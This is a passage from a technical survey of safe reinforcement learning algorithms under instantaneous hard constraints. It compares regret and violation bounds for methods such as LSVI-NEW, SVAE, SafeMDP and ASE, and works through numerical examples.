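*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) presents LSVI-NEW, an algorithm that with high probability stays within the limit at every step of every episode. The paper describes each transition by d known features and assumes that the transition's probability and mean cost are linear in those features, so the learner can estimate the cost of a transition it has never tried.

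The learner also starts with a seed safe subgraph, which contains the states and actions that one safe policy uses. The learner knows the cost of one transition in this subgraph at each step.

To move beyond the seed, the learner needs intermediate actions. Shi and colleagues assume star convexity, which roughly means that the learner can choose actions with features anywhere on the line between those of a known safe action and those of any other action. For example, a robot that can drive at a safe 2 metres per second or a doubtful 6 can also choose any speed in between. Suppose the safe speed has a mean cost of 0.3 and the doubtful one might have a mean cost as high as 1. Then 3 metres per second, a quarter of the way from the safe speed to the doubtful one, has a mean cost of at most 0.475, which is within a limit of 0.5. This works like the mixtures in the previous section, except that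 the mean cost is within the limit every time the robot uses that speed.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. It explores only the seed subgraph at first, for a number of episodes that grows like √K.
2. Before each later episode, it computes a pessimistic cost for every transition and applies the backward rules with these costs.
3. It estimates future reward optimistically and chooses the best action that the rules allow.

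Optimism about reward alone isn't enough in step 3, because the backward rules may exclude the best first action even when the learner knows it is harmless, if the learner is still unsure about a state two steps later. LSVI-NEW therefore adds bonuses for uncertainty about the safety of the current transition, later transitions and the first step of the episode. These bonuses make the learner explore where uncertainty about safety is ruling out the better path.

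Its regret is of order

dH³√(dK)/Δc.

Δc measures the room the seed leaves for exploration, which is the limit minus the highest known cost in the seed, minus an allowance for how much an action's cost can vary with the next state. Suppose the seed's costs at three steps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the limit is 0.5 and the allowance is 0.1. Then Δc is 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.1. Because Δc depends on the highest cost, a single step with a cost close to the limit makes Δc small for the whole problem.

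Shi and colleagues compare this with an unconstrained rate of dH²√K. With five features, ten steps and Δc = 0.1, the constraint multiplies the bound by about 220. Without constants and logarithms, the bound falls below the trivial maximum of HK only after 125 million episodes.

They also prove that the regret of any safe algorithm is at least of order

max{dH√K, H/Δc²},

and conclude that the dependence on Δc is necessary. But the term with Δc doesn't grow with K. In the same example it is 1,000, compared with 50,000 for the other term after a million episodes. The lower bound therefore doesn't show that the √K term has to be divided by Δc.

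The one-step example in the previous section suggests that it does. We can replace the random draw in that example with an intermediate action, and the learner must still stay short of the most rewarding action by an amount proportional to 1/(Δc√K) for the whole run.

The regret bound also requires that similar actions earn similar rewards and lead to similar situations. Without this assumption, an action very close to the best one could earn much less, and the learner might never make up the difference.

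### Why the learner must know what can happen next

LSVI-NEW is given the set of possible next states, but not their probabilities. Shi and colleagues argue that no safe learner can have sublinear regret without that set.

In the robot example, suppose the learner knows that the ramp is dangerous but not whether going fast can lead there. If it assumes that going fast can lead to the ramp, it never goes fast. It then loses 1 in every episode if going fast always leads to the hall and earns 1 more. If it wrongly assumes that going fast can't lead to the ramp, it will eventually end up there.

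As in Heaven or Hell, the learner can find out whether an action is safe only by taking the risk of trying it. Resets don't help, because a step-wise limit forbids even one bad episode.

The argument assumes that the learner can't infer the possible next states from anything else, such as the smoothness assumptions in the next section. The required knowledge is plausible when a robot can only move to adjacent tiles, but less so when wheels slip or parts fail. An operator could list every conceivable next state as a precaution, but each listed state that can't actually occur may permanently rule out a good action.

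### A known safe action in every state

If every state has a safe action, dead ends can't occur and the learner can judge each step separately. Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021) studied this case in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. They assume linear costs, star convexity, and a learner that knows a safe action for every state.

Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, list its regret as √(d³H⁴K). Shi and colleagues give a rate larger by a factor of H divided by the safe action's slack, which Wei, Liu and Ying seem to omit. Shi and colleagues report the same rate for LSVI-NEW, even though it also has to avoid unsafe states.

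*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies linear problems whose feature sets are not convex. Its learner estimates how much an action's safety cost exceeds that of the known safe action in the same state, then adds an allowance for error that depends on the difference between the two actions' features. This sum exceeds the true difference in cost by at most twice the allowance. If the safe action has a cost of 0.3, the limit is 0.5 and another action has a true cost of 0.4, the learner is guaranteed to accept the other action once the allowance is below 0.05.

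Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* that star convexity fails in the finite problems that most of this report has considered. A table of separate states and actions has no intermediate actions, and data about one action give no information about another. If the costs are unknown, a learner that may never violate the limit can't try anything outside its seed, because the first trial might be a violation. Learners must therefore accept some violations or permanently give up any better policy.

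### Starting without a safe policy

SUCBVI, the algorithm by Xiong and colleagues, needs no safe starting policy and initially treats every state as safe. Costs depend only on the state. Before each episode, the learner computes the lowest plausible cost of each state and applies the backward rules, counting only the next states it has observed. It therefore rules out an action only after it has evidence of danger. If a state seems to have no safe action, the learner ignores cost there and maximises reward.

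Xiong and colleagues count only the excesses above the limit, and prove that their total is at most of order

√(SHK) + S²AH².

The first term comes from uncertainty about costs, and the second from transitions the learner has not seen before. The learner can encounter at most S²AH new transitions, and after each one it may violate the limit for the rest of the episode. In the 20-state task, with 4 actions and 10 steps, that allows 16,000 new transitions and 160,000 units of violation. Cost uncertainty adds about 4,000 units over 80,000 episodes. If each action had at most three possible next states in each state, there could be at most 2,400 new transitions and 24,000 units of violation.

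When every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least g, the first term becomes S/g. Apart from logarithms, the total then stops growing with the number of episodes.

The paper's abstract gives a regret bound of √H times the unconstrained rate, while its main theorem gives a bound equal to that rate. The abstract's bound is more consistent with the size of the algorithm's exploration bonus. Neither bound includes a factor for the slack in the constraint, because the learner can test a doubtful action by trying it.

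A learner with no prior knowledge of safety cannot avoid some violation. Xiong and colleagues prove that any algorithm with regret of at most HK/24 on every problem must have a total violation of order √(SHK) on some problem.

They also show that the constraint can make learning harder. They construct problems on which an unconstrained learner can achieve regret of about T^(1/4), where T is the total number of steps, but any learner that keeps its violations to order √T has regret of at least order √(HST) on one of them. For a million steps, T^(1/4) is about 32 and √T is 1,000.

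Wei, Liu and Ying extend this approach to linear features. Their algorithm, LSVI-AE, uses optimistic estimates of both reward and cost, and by design tries actions early on that may turn out to be unsafe. It chooses the action with the highest estimated reward minus a penalty on estimated cost above the limit. The penalty rate rises after each violation and, unlike the Lagrange multipliers in earlier sections, never falls, so a step below the cost limit does not offset a step above it.

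LSVI-AE has regret of order √(d³H⁴K) and total violation of order H√(dK). With five features and ten steps, that is about 1.1 million units of regret and 22,000 units of violation over a million episodes. The regret rate is lower than LSVI-NEW's by a factor of H/Δc, or 100 if Δc is 0.1, although the two papers model the dynamics differently. Wei, Liu and Ying also assume that every state has a safe action, though the learner may not know which one it is, so dead ends like the ramp are excluded.

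Accepting small violations makes safety cheap in reward-free exploration too. A second algorithm by Xiong and colleagues, SRF-UCRL, delivers a policy that is within ε of the safe optimum and has an expected violation of at most ε. It needs about

S²AH²/ε + H⁴SA/ε²

episodes, multiplied by a factor of log(1/δ) + S. The second term is the rate for the unconstrained algorithm on which they based it. In the 20-state task with ε = 0.5, the constraint adds 10% to the number of episodes. The bound for SWEET in the previous section has a factor of 1/ζ² instead, but SWEET must satisfy its expected-cost limit in every exploration episode.

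### How a constraint can make learning easier

A constraint leaves the learner fewer policies to consider, and the remaining ones may be easier to evaluate. The learner can measure a policy's value from one episode if the policy earns the same reward every time, but has to average over many episodes if the reward varies at random.

Zuo and colleagues illustrate this with three versions of a task that differ only in their costs. Their proof contains a similar task with specific rewards. At the first step, the learner can either move to state A for certain or take a gamble that leads to A or B with equal probability. In A it earns 1. In B it can choose an action that earns 1 or one that earns 0. With these rewards, the three cases are:

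- **The constraint removes the gamble.** Both actions in B exceed the limit, so B is a dead end and the gamble is unsafe. The learner moves to A and always earns 1.
- **The gamble stays but doesn't affect reward.** In B, only the action that earns 1 is safe. The next state is random, but the reward is always 1.
- **The gamble stays and affects reward.** Moving directly to A is unsafe, and in B only the action that earns 0 is safe. The reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, which gives a variance of 1/4.

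In the first two versions, every available policy has zero variance, whereas some would have a variance of 1/4 without a constraint. More generally, if rewards are deterministic, the variance of a safe policy's return is at most nD²/4, where n is the number of random transitions on a safe path and D is the largest difference any of them makes to later expected reward. With two random transitions that each make a difference of at most 1, the variance is at most 0.5, compared with a general maximum of 25 for a ten-step episode.

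The learner still has to discover which actions are unsafe. Zuo and colleagues measure how hard this is with a number C. An action that exceeds the limit by x contributes 1/x² to C, because small excesses are hard to detect. If an action is unsafe only because it may lead to a dead end, it contributes the difficulty of recognising the dead end divided by the probability of reaching it.

In the robot example, each action at Stairs exceeds the limit by 0.5 and counts 4, so Stairs counts 8. Both actions at Ramp lead to Stairs, so Ramp counts 16. Going fast reaches Ramp with probability 0.1, so it counts 160. Going right in the hall adds about 11, so C is about 171. If going fast reached Ramp with probability 0.01 instead of 0.1, C would be about 1,611.

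The algorithm by Zuo and colleagues, SVAE, finds candidate safe actions in much the same way as SUCBVI, but allows costs to depend on actions. It explores less where rewards vary less. It doesn't use variance to judge costs, because an unsafe action can have exactly the same cost many times before a rare high one appears. SVAE needs no known safe policy and assumes only that one exists from the starting state. Its regret is of order

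√(SAHK·Var*) + S√(AH³·min{K, C}) + S²AH²,

where Var* is the largest variance of the return among safe policies. In the first term, the variance the learner actually encounters before its first unsafe action in each episode can replace K·Var* if it is smaller.

Suppose that the unconstrained 20-state task has the maximum variance of 25, and that a constraint reduces it to 0.5 but adds an identification difficulty of C = 10,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bounds are:

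| Episodes | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 200,000 | 292,000 |
| 100 million | 1.57 million | 486,000 |

The safety constraint worsens the regret bound over shorter runs, when the learner is still finding out what is unsafe, but improves it over longer ones. This comparison is between upper bounds and excludes any reward lost because the constraint forbids the best policy.

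Zuo and colleagues also prove that, for given values v of the variance and C of the identification difficulty, any algorithm must have regret of at least order

√(SAHKv) + √(SAH·min{K, C})

on some problem with approximately those values. Low variance therefore can't compensate for safety that is hard to identify. One of their constructions hides a single safe action in each of many situations, and the learner has to search for it even though every safe policy has the same return each time. The second term in SVAE's regret bound is larger than the corresponding lower bound by a factor of H√S, or about 45 in the 20-state task, so a better algorithm may exist.

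The tradeoff is that SVAE violates the limit while it learns. Its total violation is at most of order H√(SAK) + S²AH², and the first term becomes SAH/g if every cost above the limit exceeds it by at least g.

An experiment with a two-step task shows what causes these violations. One action is safe and earns 0.4, while the unsafe action earns 0.5 but sometimes leads to a dead end where both actions exceed the limit by 0.2. When Zuo and colleagues reduced the probability of reaching the dead end from 40% to 5%, the average number of times SVAE took the unsafe action before ruling it out rose from 117 to 932. But SVAE reached the dead end about 46 times in either case, so its total violation was the same.

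In a second set of runs, they kept the probability at 20% and reduced the excess from 0.3 to 0.1. The learner needed many more visits to the dead end to detect the smaller excess, an average of 214 instead of 26, so the total violation rose from 7.8 to 21.4. Making the danger rarer had also delayed detection, but it had not increased the total violation.

Violations can also make regret look better than it should. In a navigation task on a 5×5 grid, SVAE's regret after 10,000 episodes was −2,406, because the learner often earned more than the best safe policy by breaking the limit. In the episodes where its policy had a lower value than the best safe policy, its losses totaled 1,428, about 45% less than SUCBVI's. SVAE's expected violation fell from 0.38 per episode in the first 500 episodes to 0.05 in the last 500. For these runs, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the exploration bonus by 0.0003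 and the allowance for cost uncertainty by 0.3, so the proven bounds don't apply to them.

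## Proofs that a safe region can grow, and where it stops

A learner that may never break a step-wise limit can leave its starting states only if it can use data about one state to judge others. It can do this if similar states are about equally safe, because it can then use measurements in safe states to infer which neighbouring states are also safe. Several papers prove that under this kind of assumption, the region a learner certifies as safe grows until it reaches a well-defined boundary. The learner avoids a permanent loss of reward if the optimal safe policy stays inside that boundary.

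### The ability to return

A rover at the bottom of a steep crater may be undamaged but unable to do anything useful again. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore define safety as the ability to return to the starting state. In their definition, an operator may recall the robot at a random time, and a policy is δ-safe if the robot then has a probability of at least δ of getting back.

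The robot doesn't know exactly how its environment responds, so it needs a single way of returning that works in enough of the environments it considers possible. Suppose one of two paths leads home and the other ends in a pit, and the robot considers both arrangements equally likely. The robot is certain that a way home exists, but it has only a 50% chance of picking the right path.

Averaging the possible worlds into a single model can hide this kind of danger. Suppose an action either always brings the robot home or never does, again with equal probability. The robot's chance of returning is 50%, however often it tries. In the averaged model, though, each attempt succeeds half the time, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get home.

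Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so an efficient method that works in every case is unlikely. Their algorithm uses the averaged model but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty about each transition to get a lower bound on the probability of return. Every policy that passes this stricter test is δ-safe, but some δ-safe policies fail it. In one of their grid examples, a move has a 20% chance of cutting off the robot's return. The algorithm overestimates this risk by a factor of two, so the robot would not make the move even if the operator accepted a 30% risk.

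In their simulation of a rover on two square kilometres of Martian terrain, an explorer with no safety constraint soon got stuck in a crater. The rover gained 2.4 times as much information as that explorer with δ = 0.98, and 11 times as much with δ = 0.70. Some caution therefore helped exploration, but too much made it much less productive.

When transitions are random, safety has to be tested for the whole policy rather than for each action separately, because risk accumulates. If an action has a 10% chance of breaking the robot, the robot has a 90% chance of returning after taking it once, but only a 35% chance after taking it ten times. The papers below can work with regions of safe states or actions because they include a state or action only if the learner is certain to be able to return from it, provided that the learner's confidence intervals are correct.

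### Growing a region from a seed

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, proved what they believe is the first result on complete exploration under a safety constraint. Each state s has a safety value g(s), and the learner may visit only states where g(s) is at least a threshold h. The learner doesn't know g but can take noisy measurements of it in the states it visits.

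However, the learner does know where every action leads, and no action has a random outcome. The same is true of SNO-MDP and CoLSAFE-MDP, two later algorithms discussed below. All three learn an unknown safety function under known dynamics, so their guarantees don't cover unknown dynamics. Turchetta and colleagues argue that the safety function can represent some of the uncertainty about the environment. For example, in their model of a Mars rover, every move succeeds and slopes too steep to climb count as unsafe, but this doesn't account for wheels that slip at random.

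The SafeMDP algorithm models g with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Before any measurements, the process gives each state an average safety value and a standard deviation, and a kernel function specifies how strongly the values at any two states are correlated. Suppose the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1 everywhere, and the learner measures a value of exactly 1 at one state. At a neighbour with a correlation of 0.9, the estimate rises to 0.9 and the standard deviation falls to 0.44. At a distant state with a correlation of 0.2, the estimate rises to 0.2 and the standard deviation falls to 0.98. The confidence interval at each state is the estimate plus or minus √β standard deviations, so a larger β makes the learner more cautious.

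The learner also knows a constant L such that g changes by at most L per unit of distance. It starts from a seed, a set of states that it knows to be safe and can move between. It then repeats the following steps:

1. It updates the confidence interval for each state and intersects it with the earlier ones, so that an interval never widens.
2. It applies a smoothness test. A state passes if some state in the region has a lower bound high enough to remain above h after the largest possible drop between the two.
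3. It adds a passing state to the region if it can step there from the region and can return to the region through states that have also passed.
4. It finds the states in the region where a favourable measurement would allow a new state to pass. It travels to the one with the widest interval by the shortest safe path, and measures g there.

The learner stops when no such states remain or when all their intervals are at most ε wide. The return condition in step 3 can delay growth. If a one-way loop of three states leaves the region and comes back, the learner can't enter the first state until all three have passed the smoothness test.

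To describe how far the region grows, Turchetta and colleagues define the safely reachable set. Suppose the learner knows g to within ε at every state in a set S. It can then certify a new state s if some state s′ in S satisfies

g(s′) − ε − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between the two states, and if s also meets the reach and return conditions. Starting with the seed and repeating this until nothing more can join gives the safely reachable set at tolerance ε. At tolerance zero, the learner has perfect measurements, and the set is the largest that the smoothness test could ever certify.

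The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never visits an unsafe state, and that after a finite number of measurements

reachable set at tolerance ε ⊆ certified region ⊆ reachable set at tolerance zero.

The required number of measurements is proportional to the number of safely reachable states divided by ε², multiplied by β and by a measure of how much information the data can give about g. The proof's formula for β is very conservative. With 20 reachable states, ε = 0.05, a noise level of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the bound is more than 70 billion measurements. Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2 in their experiments, so the theorem doesn't cover those runs.

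### A corridor where growth can stop

Suppose three neighbouring states in a corridor have safety values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The threshold is 0, so all three are safe. The learner starts in the first state and can measure safety to within 0.05. Which states it can certify as safe depends on the assumed limit on how much safety can change per step.

| Assumed change per step | Second state, judged from the first | Third state, judged from the second |
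|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 − 0.05 − 0.3 = 0.15, certified | 0.3 − 0.05 − 0.3 = −0.05, not certified |
| 0.2 | 0.5 − 0.05 − 0.2 = 0.25, certified | 0.3 − 0.05 − 0.2 = 0.05, certified |

If the learner assumes a change of 0.3, further measurements of the second state won't help. Without measurement error, the result for the third state would be exactly 0, but any finite number of noisy measurements leaves some error. With an assumed change of 0.31, even perfect measurements would not be enough.

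The largest actual change in the corridor is 0.2, so an assumption of 0.3 is correct but too cautious, and the learner never enters the third state. Assuming too small a change is dangerous. Suppose the corridor continues to a fourth state with a safety value of −0.1. A learner that assumed a change of at most 0.1 would calculate 0.2 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.05 from the third state and enter the fourth, which is unsafe. Since the learner must know L before it starts, the operator has to choose between these two errors with little evidence.

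A finer grid can help the safe region grow. If we add a state with a safety value of 0.25 halfway between the second and third states, an assumed change of 0.3 per original step becomes 0.15 per half step. The learner can certify the new state, because 0.3 − 0.05 − 0.15 = 0.10, and then the third, because 0.25 − 0.05 − 0.15 = 0.05. Turchetta and colleagues say that a finer grid would have let their rover's learner generalise to neighbouring states even with more cautious settings. But the extra states increase the bound on the number of measurements.

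A state can thus be used to certify a neighbour as safe only if its own safety exceeds the threshold by ε plus L times the distance between them. The certified region eventually contains the optimal safe policy if a chain of such certifications leads from the seed to every state the policy visits and the return condition holds along the way. A policy that takes a shortcut along the edge of a cliff may fail these conditions even if every step is safe.

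The region also cannot shrink if safety doesn't change over time. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018) drop this assumption in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety using Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Process*. One of their examples is a lunar rover near the Moon's poles, where the light it needs for power changes. The learner must then allow for changes over time as well as distance. If safety in the corridor could also fall by 0.1 per time step, the third state would fail even with an assumed change of 0.2 per unit of distance, because 0.3 − 0.05 − 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.05. A safe return path must also remain safe until the robot uses it. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar prove that their learner stays safe with high probability, but a region that can shrink may have no final size to converge to.

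### Rewarding areas that stay out of reach

Suppose the corridor's safety values are 0.5, −0.1 and 0.6, so an unsafe strip separates two safe states. The near state gives a reward of 1 per step and the far state gives 10. If the only way across is through the strip, the learner never reaches the far state. The optimal safe policy never reaches it either, so this loss of 9 per step doesn't count as regret.

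If the robot can jump over the strip, the optimal safe policy jumps to the far state and earns 10 per step, but SafeMDP can never certify that state as safe. Safety changes by 0.7 between the strip and the far state, so L must be at least 0.7. The far state is two steps from the near state, so SafeMDP could certify it only if the near state had a safety value of more than 1.4, and its value is 0.5.

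This holds for other numbers too. If the near state were safe enough to guarantee the safety of the landing place, it would also guarantee the safety of the strip, which is closer. But the strip is unsafe, so with a correct L, the smoothness test can never certify anything on the other side. More samples make the learner surer of the near state's safety but don't remove this obstacle. The learner therefore loses 9 per step forever relative to the optimal safe policy.

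The return condition protects a learner from places where it might get stuck with no safe action, but it can also rule out places where staying would be best. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, SafeMDP would not enter Heaven even if it knew which action led there, because it could never leave. The condition would also keep a robot out of a valley that it could roll down into but not climb out of, even if it could work there safely for the rest of its life.

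### Near-optimal within which set?

SafeMDP maps safe states but doesn't maximise reward. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, add an unknown reward function. Their algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the certified region much as SafeMDP does, then uses optimistic reward estimates to search for the most rewarding policy inside it. They prove that the resulting policy is near-optimal, which is why the survey discussed earlier credits SNO-MDP with both safety during training and near-optimal reward.

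However, Wachi and Sui define the optimal policy as the best one that stays within the safely reachable set at the chosen tolerance, so their guarantee doesn't count reward the learner loses because it can't certify a safe state. Suppose the three safe states in the original corridor give rewards of 1, 2 and 10, and the robot can stay where it is. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the third state is worth 100 and staying in the second is worth 20. If the assumed change per step is 0.3, the third state lies outside the safely reachable set, so a learner that ends up in the second state counts as optimal even though it earns a fifth of what it safely could.

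Mapping the whole safe region before pursuing reward can also waste time. SNO-MDP therefore has an optional early-stopping rule, ES², which compares the least reward the robot might get inside the region with the most it might get outside. If the robot is guaranteed 5 per step where it is and no uncertain state could give more than 4, exploring further can't increase its reward. Wachi and Sui prove that near-optimality still holds with this rule. But the rule assumes that every state that might be safe is safe, so in practice it often keeps the robot exploring too long. A more practical version accounts for how likely each state is to be safe, but it has no guarantee about reward. Neither version affects the safety guarantee.

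Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a method that needs much less computing time. Their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, estimates a state's safety as a weighted average of the measurements taken within a distance λ. Its margin of error is

Lλ + a noise term that shrinks roughly like 1/√N,

where N is the number of nearby measurements. The first part never shrinks, because the average includes other states whose safety may differ by as much as Lλ.

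In the original corridor, with L = 0.2 and λ equal to one step, the margin of error is always at least 0.2. Even if the estimates are exactly right, the lower bound for the second state is only 0.1, so the learner can't certify the third state after subtracting a possible drop of 0.2. A λ of a quarter of a step would reduce this minimum to 0.05 and let the learner certify the third state, but then measurements in one state would no longer improve the estimate for the next.

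The operator chooses a target error β̄, which must be greater than Lλ. Murali and colleagues prove that safety exploration ends after at most

D·S·N(β̄)

transitions. D is the longest of the shortest paths between certified states, S is the number of states, and N(β̄) is the number of nearby measurements needed to reduce the error to β̄. The policy that the learner follows afterwards has a value within 2β̄/(1 − γ) of the optimum "restricted to the safe space".

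One of their experiments uses a grid of 20 by 20 states, with L = 0.08, λ = 1, a noise level of 0.04 and γ = 0.99. If we choose β̄ = 0.1, N(β̄) is about 100. If we take D as 38, the distance between opposite corners of the grid, the exploration bound is about 1.5 million transitions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible value is 100, and the policy is guaranteed to be within 20 of the optimum. Since β̄ must be above 0.08, more data cannot reduce the guaranteed gap below 16 at these settings. Murali and colleagues expect exploration to take less time in practice, because one measurement improves the estimates for several states. But they acknowledge that their algorithm expands the region more cautiously than SNO-MDP and needs more steps.

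The CoLSAFE-MDP theorem's guarantee over "the safe space" is best read as near-optimality among the policies that the learner has certified. Extending it to all safe states would require a further assumption. The learner chooses the best policy inside the certified region under optimistic rewards, and the proof assumes that this policy looks at least as good as the optimal safe one. That is true only if the optimal safe policy also stays inside the certified region. Unlike the SafeMDP theorem, the CoLSAFE-MDP results don't guarantee that the region will reach a particular size.

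### Learning about danger by analogy

Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, study the case that the three algorithms above leave out, in which transitions are random and unknown to the learner. The learner does know the rewards, and a negative reward marks a dangerous action. For example, it knows that hitting the ground is bad but not which movements lead to a fall. They note that Moldovan and Abbeel also allow for unknown random transitions but assume that the learner can calculate a state's transitions from observable features, such as the height of the terrain.

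Their example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope close to the ground before crossing between two tall buildings. The two ropes are different states, but a step has the same effect on the walker's position on both. The operator gives the learner a list of such analogies. For an action a in state s and an action ã in state s̃, a function α matches each possible next state s′ of the first with an equivalent next state of the second, and Δ limits the difference between their probabilities:

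Σ |P(s′ | s, a) − P(α(s′) | s̃, ã)| ≤ Δ, summed over s′.

If a practice step keeps the walker balanced 95% of the time and makes him wobble the other 5%, and Δ is 0.02, then the same step on the real rope keeps him balanced at least 94% of the time. This lets the learner estimate an action's effects before taking it.

The algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), starts with a small set of safe actions and works as follows:

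1. It computes the policy that would earn the most if the uncertain transitions turned out favourably.
2. If all the actions this policy might take are in the certified set, it follows the policy.
3. Otherwise, it identifies the uncertified actions that the policy would take at the edge of the set. It then practises certified actions that are analogous to those actions or to the ones it would need for a safe return.
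4. It adds an action to the set once the data show that a safe way back exists, whatever happens at random.

The learner therefore expands the safe set only in directions that look rewarding.

The guarantee has two parts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never takes a dangerous action, however long the run. The number of steps at which its expected future reward is more than ε below that of the best safe policy is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem and the other relevant quantities. A policy is "safe" here if it uses only actions from which a return to the initial set is certain and free of danger. This set of actions depends on the real transitions and not on what the learner can certify, so the standard is more demanding than the one for SNO-MDP, though it still excludes places like Heaven.

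Roderick and colleagues need five assumptions to prove this:

- The learner starts in a known set of safe actions and can move freely within it.
- It can also move freely between all the states in the larger set that defines the best safe policy.
- Travel within such sets is reasonably fast. The learner can reach any state within a limited number of steps with a probability of at least one half.
- Every possible transition has a probability of at least τ, and the learner knows τ.
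- For any safe action at the edge of the certified set, there is a return path whose actions all have close analogues in the set, with Δ at most τ/4.

Like LSVI-NEW, ASE needs a list of the states each action might lead to. LSVI-NEW receives this list in advance, but ASE can build it from data if given τ. If an outcome has a probability of 1%, the chance of not seeing it in 1,000 trials is about 1 in 23,000. But 1,000 trials are too few to rule out an outcome with a probability of one in a million.

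The limit of τ/4 lets the learner apply this knowledge to untried actions. With τ = 0.02, every outcome has a probability of either zero or at least 0.02. If two actions had different possible outcomes, the probability of at least one outcome would differ by at least 0.02, more than the 0.005 that the analogy allows. The learner can therefore find out what might happen on the real rope by observing the practice rope.

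Ignoring constants, the bound on the number of suboptimal steps is about 4 trillion for 20 states and 4 actions, with γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5, τ = 0.01, a travel time of 10 steps and 95% confidence. Roderick and colleagues say that they didn't try to make the bound tight, and that it doesn't reflect the benefit of exploring only in rewarding directions. They aimed to show that a learner facing unknown random dynamics can be safe at every step and still approach the best safe policy.

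It can do so only because the fifth assumption ensures that the certified set can always grow when necessary. In the corridor, the equivalent would be to assume that every safe state has a stepping stone next to it. The assumption holds for the tightrope walker if the practice rope reproduces everything that can happen on the real one, including turning round and walking back. If wind between the buildings makes the real rope sway in ways the practice rope never does, there may be no certified action similar enough to the ones he needs. Roderick and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption, the learner might lose the ability to expand its safe set and then act suboptimally forever.

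## Proofs for continuous systems with learned dynamics models

A robot whose position and speed vary continuously almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so it can't learn its dynamics by counting where each action leads. It can still learn them if similar actions in similar states have similar effects. SafeMDP and SNO-MDP rely on this kind of smoothness to learn an unknown safety function under known dynamics. The learners in this section know which states and actions are costly but have to learn the dynamics, which take the form

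next state = f(state, action) + noise

for some unknown smooth function f.

### Safe under every model that fits the data

Suppose a cart stands 1 metre from a wall, and a command of size u moves it g × u metres. The learner's data are consistent with any g between 0.5 and 1.5. A command of 0.7 would be harmless for most of these values but would drive the cart into the wall if g were 1.5, so a safe learner accepts commands only up to about 0.67. Once data from small commands narrow the range to between 0.9 and 1.1, the learner can accept commands up to about 0.91, although it has never tried one that large.

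The methods below do the same with whole policies. After n episodes, the learner has a set Mₙ of models that fit all its data, and it treats a policy π as safe only if

max V_c(π, f) ≤ b, over all f in Mₙ.

Here V_c(π, f) is the expected cost that π would have if f were the true dynamics. If Mₙ contains the true dynamics, every policy that passes this test is safe. New data can only remove models from Mₙ, so the maximum never rises and the set of certified policies can grow but not shrink.

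To construct Mₙ, the learner fits a Gaussian process to its data and keeps the functions that stay within β standard deviations of the estimate everywhere. The proofs assume a known bound B on the norm of f, which measures how large and irregular f is relative to the kernel. For example, if the values of f at two inputs each have a prior standard deviation of 1 and the kernel gives them a correlation of 0.98, they can differ by at most 0.2B.

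Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use

β = B + √(2(γ + 1 + log(d/δ))),

where d is the number of state coordinates and γ is the information gain, defined below. With B = 1, γ = 10, two coordinates and 95% confidence, β is about 6.4.

### How much there is to learn

If f is smooth, new measurements soon resemble old ones, so the amount that a learner can find out about f grows slowly. The maximum information gain from N measurements makes this precise. It is

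γ_N = max ½ log det(I + K/σ²),

where the maximum is over all choices of N inputs, K is the matrix of kernel values for every pair of inputs, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

Suppose the prior standard deviation is 1 and σ is 0.1. The first measurement adds ½ log(101), or about 2.3. A second measurement at an unrelated input adds another 2.3, but repeating the first one adds only 0.34. For linear functions, γ_N grows roughly like log N times the number of state and action coordinates. For the very smooth functions modeled by the squared exponential kernel, it grows like a power of log N, with an exponent that rises by one for each extra coordinate. For rougher functions, it grows like a power of N.

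The proofs use γ_N to limit how long exploration can last. Measuring f where the learner's standard deviation is 0.05 adds ½ log(1 + 0.05²/0.1²), or about 0.11. If the total can't exceed 10, the learner can take at most about 90 such measurements. Lowering the threshold to 0.025 raises the limit to about 330. Halving the tolerated error takes roughly four times as many measurements, which explains the factor of 1/ε² in the bounds below.

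The information gain γ also enters the bounds through β, because the learner has to reduce its standard deviations further when the intervals are wider. In long runs β² is roughly proportional to γ, so the bounds contain γ², γ³ or higher powers.

### Exploring first, exploiting later

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) divides learning into two phases. The learner starts with at least one policy known to be safe. In each episode of the first phase, it ignores reward and runs whichever policy certified as safe might encounter the most uncertainty. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising reward among the certified policies. The paper's theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode's expected cost stays within the limit. It gives no lower bound on reward during the first phase.

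The version with a proof certifies a new policy only if it is close enough to one already certified. The pessimistic cost of the old policy, plus the largest difference the change in actions could make to the expected cost, must not exceed the limit. Suppose episodes last ten steps, the cost per step lies between 0 and 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the dynamics and costs change by at most 1 per unit of action. A policy whose pessimistic cost is 1 below the limit can then be used to certify only policies whose actions differ from its own by less than about 0.001.

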